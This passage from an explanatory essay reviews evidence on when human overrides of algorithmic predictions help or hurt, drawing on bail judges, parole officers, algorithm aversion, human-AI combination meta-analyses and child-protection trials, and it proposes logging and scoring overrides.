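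The overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of its usual level. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest beat it. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 2025 journal version reports the same 90–10 split.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To find out what differed, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from the facts available to the first one. The better judges made better decisions than it predicted for them, probably because they were getting something useful from facts neither algorithm had. The worse judges did worse than predicted, which suggests that they added noise.

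The details fit this reading. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the worse judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. That response was mostly general suspicion, because the earlier case had almost no bearing on the defendant in front of them.

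Some overrides may come from incentives. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their earlier behavior afterward, and misconduct hardly changed.

I would put less weight on the exact shares than on the average loss.

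*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, points out that 62 judges is a small sample. The evidence on judges and algorithms is generally weak.

Parole officers in Georgia seem to have done better. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines 8,352 cases with risk scores near the boundary between two levels of supervision. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended in 1,254 cases and lighter supervision in 941. The stricter overrides reduced reoffending, and the lighter ones had no significant effect. But closer supervision may reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so the result doesn't show that the officers identified the people whose risk the algorithm underestimated.

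### Distrust after a visible error

Dietvorst and colleagues tested how people react when they see a statistical model make mistakes. In three of their five studies, participants forecast how well business students had done, and in the other two they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Participants first saw the results of the model's forecasts, of human forecasts, of both, or of neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's.

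People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 per cent larger for the states. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better. Yet participants who had seen both were less likely to bet on the model than those who had not seen it perform. This was true even of those who had seen the model do better, although in one of the smaller studies that difference could have been chance. Participants lost confidence in the model every time they saw it err, but usually didn't lose confidence in a person after seeing them make larger errors.

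A single error is a bad reason to override the next prediction, because the 15 per cent error rate already accounts for it. But if the gearbox program is wrong about 8 of the last 20 gearboxes it passed, the engineer should suspect that something has changed and measure the error rate again, because chance alone would produce at least that many errors only about six times in a thousand.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Allowing small adjustments may therefore reduce accuracy less than giving people a free choice that leads them to abandon the algorithm. Small adjustments would not help in a broken-leg case, where a rare fact that the algorithm omits calls for a large change.

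### Combining people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

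The average combines very different results. People and the AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better alone, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better alone. Two tasks from one experiment show this pattern.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That would explain both rows, though the experiments didn't test it directly. The optimizer's curse may also explain part of the average shortfall, because the comparison uses whichever of the two scored higher in the same experiment.

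Newer AI systems haven't removed the shortfall. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) using 420 mostly newer papers. Combinations of people and AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, since few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which avoids many overrides, but the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

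Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful explanation of the 2024 result in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind that result told participants the right answer after each case, so most participants had no way to learn when the AI was wrong. With feedback, people and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, and without it they did 0.17 worse. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment had varied the feedback. It is still plausible that people override badly partly because nobody tells them how their overrides turn out.

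Two recent field trials show that an algorithm's predictions can help even when people make the final decision. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm in a trial with 4,681 observations. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29 per cent. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a similar trial on 4,752 referrals and found fewer later reports of maltreatment, with no evidence of wider racial disparities. Because both trials compared workers who had the algorithm with workers who didn't, they support giving people predictions but don't show whether the workers' overrides improved on the algorithm.

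### The case for keeping discretion

The override rule assumes that somebody knows the predictor's error rate, and often nobody does. The hospital program that predicted costs instead of illness looked accurate until researchers compared its scores with patients' health. Before then, a doctor who could see that a patient was sicker than the score implied had information that the program lacked, and a rule against overrides would have stopped the doctor from using it. The program's errors disproportionately harmed Black patients.

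When everyone uses the same formula, they all repeat its mistakes, whereas people using their own judgment make partly different ones. If every hospital follows the same treatment threshold, the patients it excludes go untreated, and nobody learns whether treatment would have helped them. Letting doctors override the threshold in some cases produces that evidence.

The best support for allowing overrides comes from a child-abuse hotline where a software fault displayed wrong risk scores. Chouldechova and her co-authors (2022) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. The staff didn't know about the fault, so they must have been using other information about the families. Their decisions also showed smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the algorithm alone would have produced.

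But discretion can harm the same groups it is meant to protect. The worse bail judges reported giving more weight to race, and in Georgia, people whom officers supervised more strictly than the algorithm recommended were less often white than people for whom officers followed it. The case for discretion is strongest when the person deciding has information the formula doesn't use. It is weaker when she knows only that the formula is biased on average, because correcting the formula would treat everyone in the affected group alike, while overrides help only those whose judge or doctor objects.

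### Logging and scoring overrides

An organization can find out whose overrides help by keeping a record. Before the outcome is known, each person should write down her own forecast, preferably before seeing the predictor's, then her final decision and her reason for any override. She should note warning signs whether or not she overrides the predictor. If an engineer records a grinding noise only when she replaces the gearbox, she can't learn from her records how often noisy gearboxes last.

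Suppose the company's log, with equal costs for both mistakes, contains 200 overrides.

| Reason given | Overrides | Prediction was wrong | Prediction was right | Net mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact outside the formula | 40 | 28 | 12 | 16 |
| General doubt about the program | 160 | 40 | 120 | −80 |
| All overrides | 200 | 68 | 132 | −64 |

If the company looked only at the total, it would ban overrides and make the 16 mistakes that overrides based on specific facts had prevented. It should instead allow those overrides and stop the ones based only on doubt. Once people know this, some will describe their doubts as specific facts, so someone should check a sample of the reasons.

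Scoring an override also requires knowing what would have happened without it, and once the engineer has replaced a gearbox, nobody can see whether it would have failed. The company could randomly choose one in ten of her replacement requests to decline, and closely monitor those gearboxes while they keep running. Doing the same with a child in danger would be unethical, so an agency might instead compare workers who are randomly assigned similar cases, as the bail study did, though this takes more data and stronger assumptions.

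A small log of overrides can mislead. If 41 per cent of someone's overrides are right, a record of 100 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 32 to 51 per cent, so she could still be right slightly more than half the time. With 400, the interval is 36 to 46 per cent. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, most of them without an override, and Angelova and colleagues still couldn't reliably say which judges belonged to the best 10 per cent. An organization will usually learn which reasons for overriding are good before it learns whose overrides are, because it can pool the overrides of everyone who gave the same reason. If one reason keeps coming up and proving right, the organization can add it to the formula.
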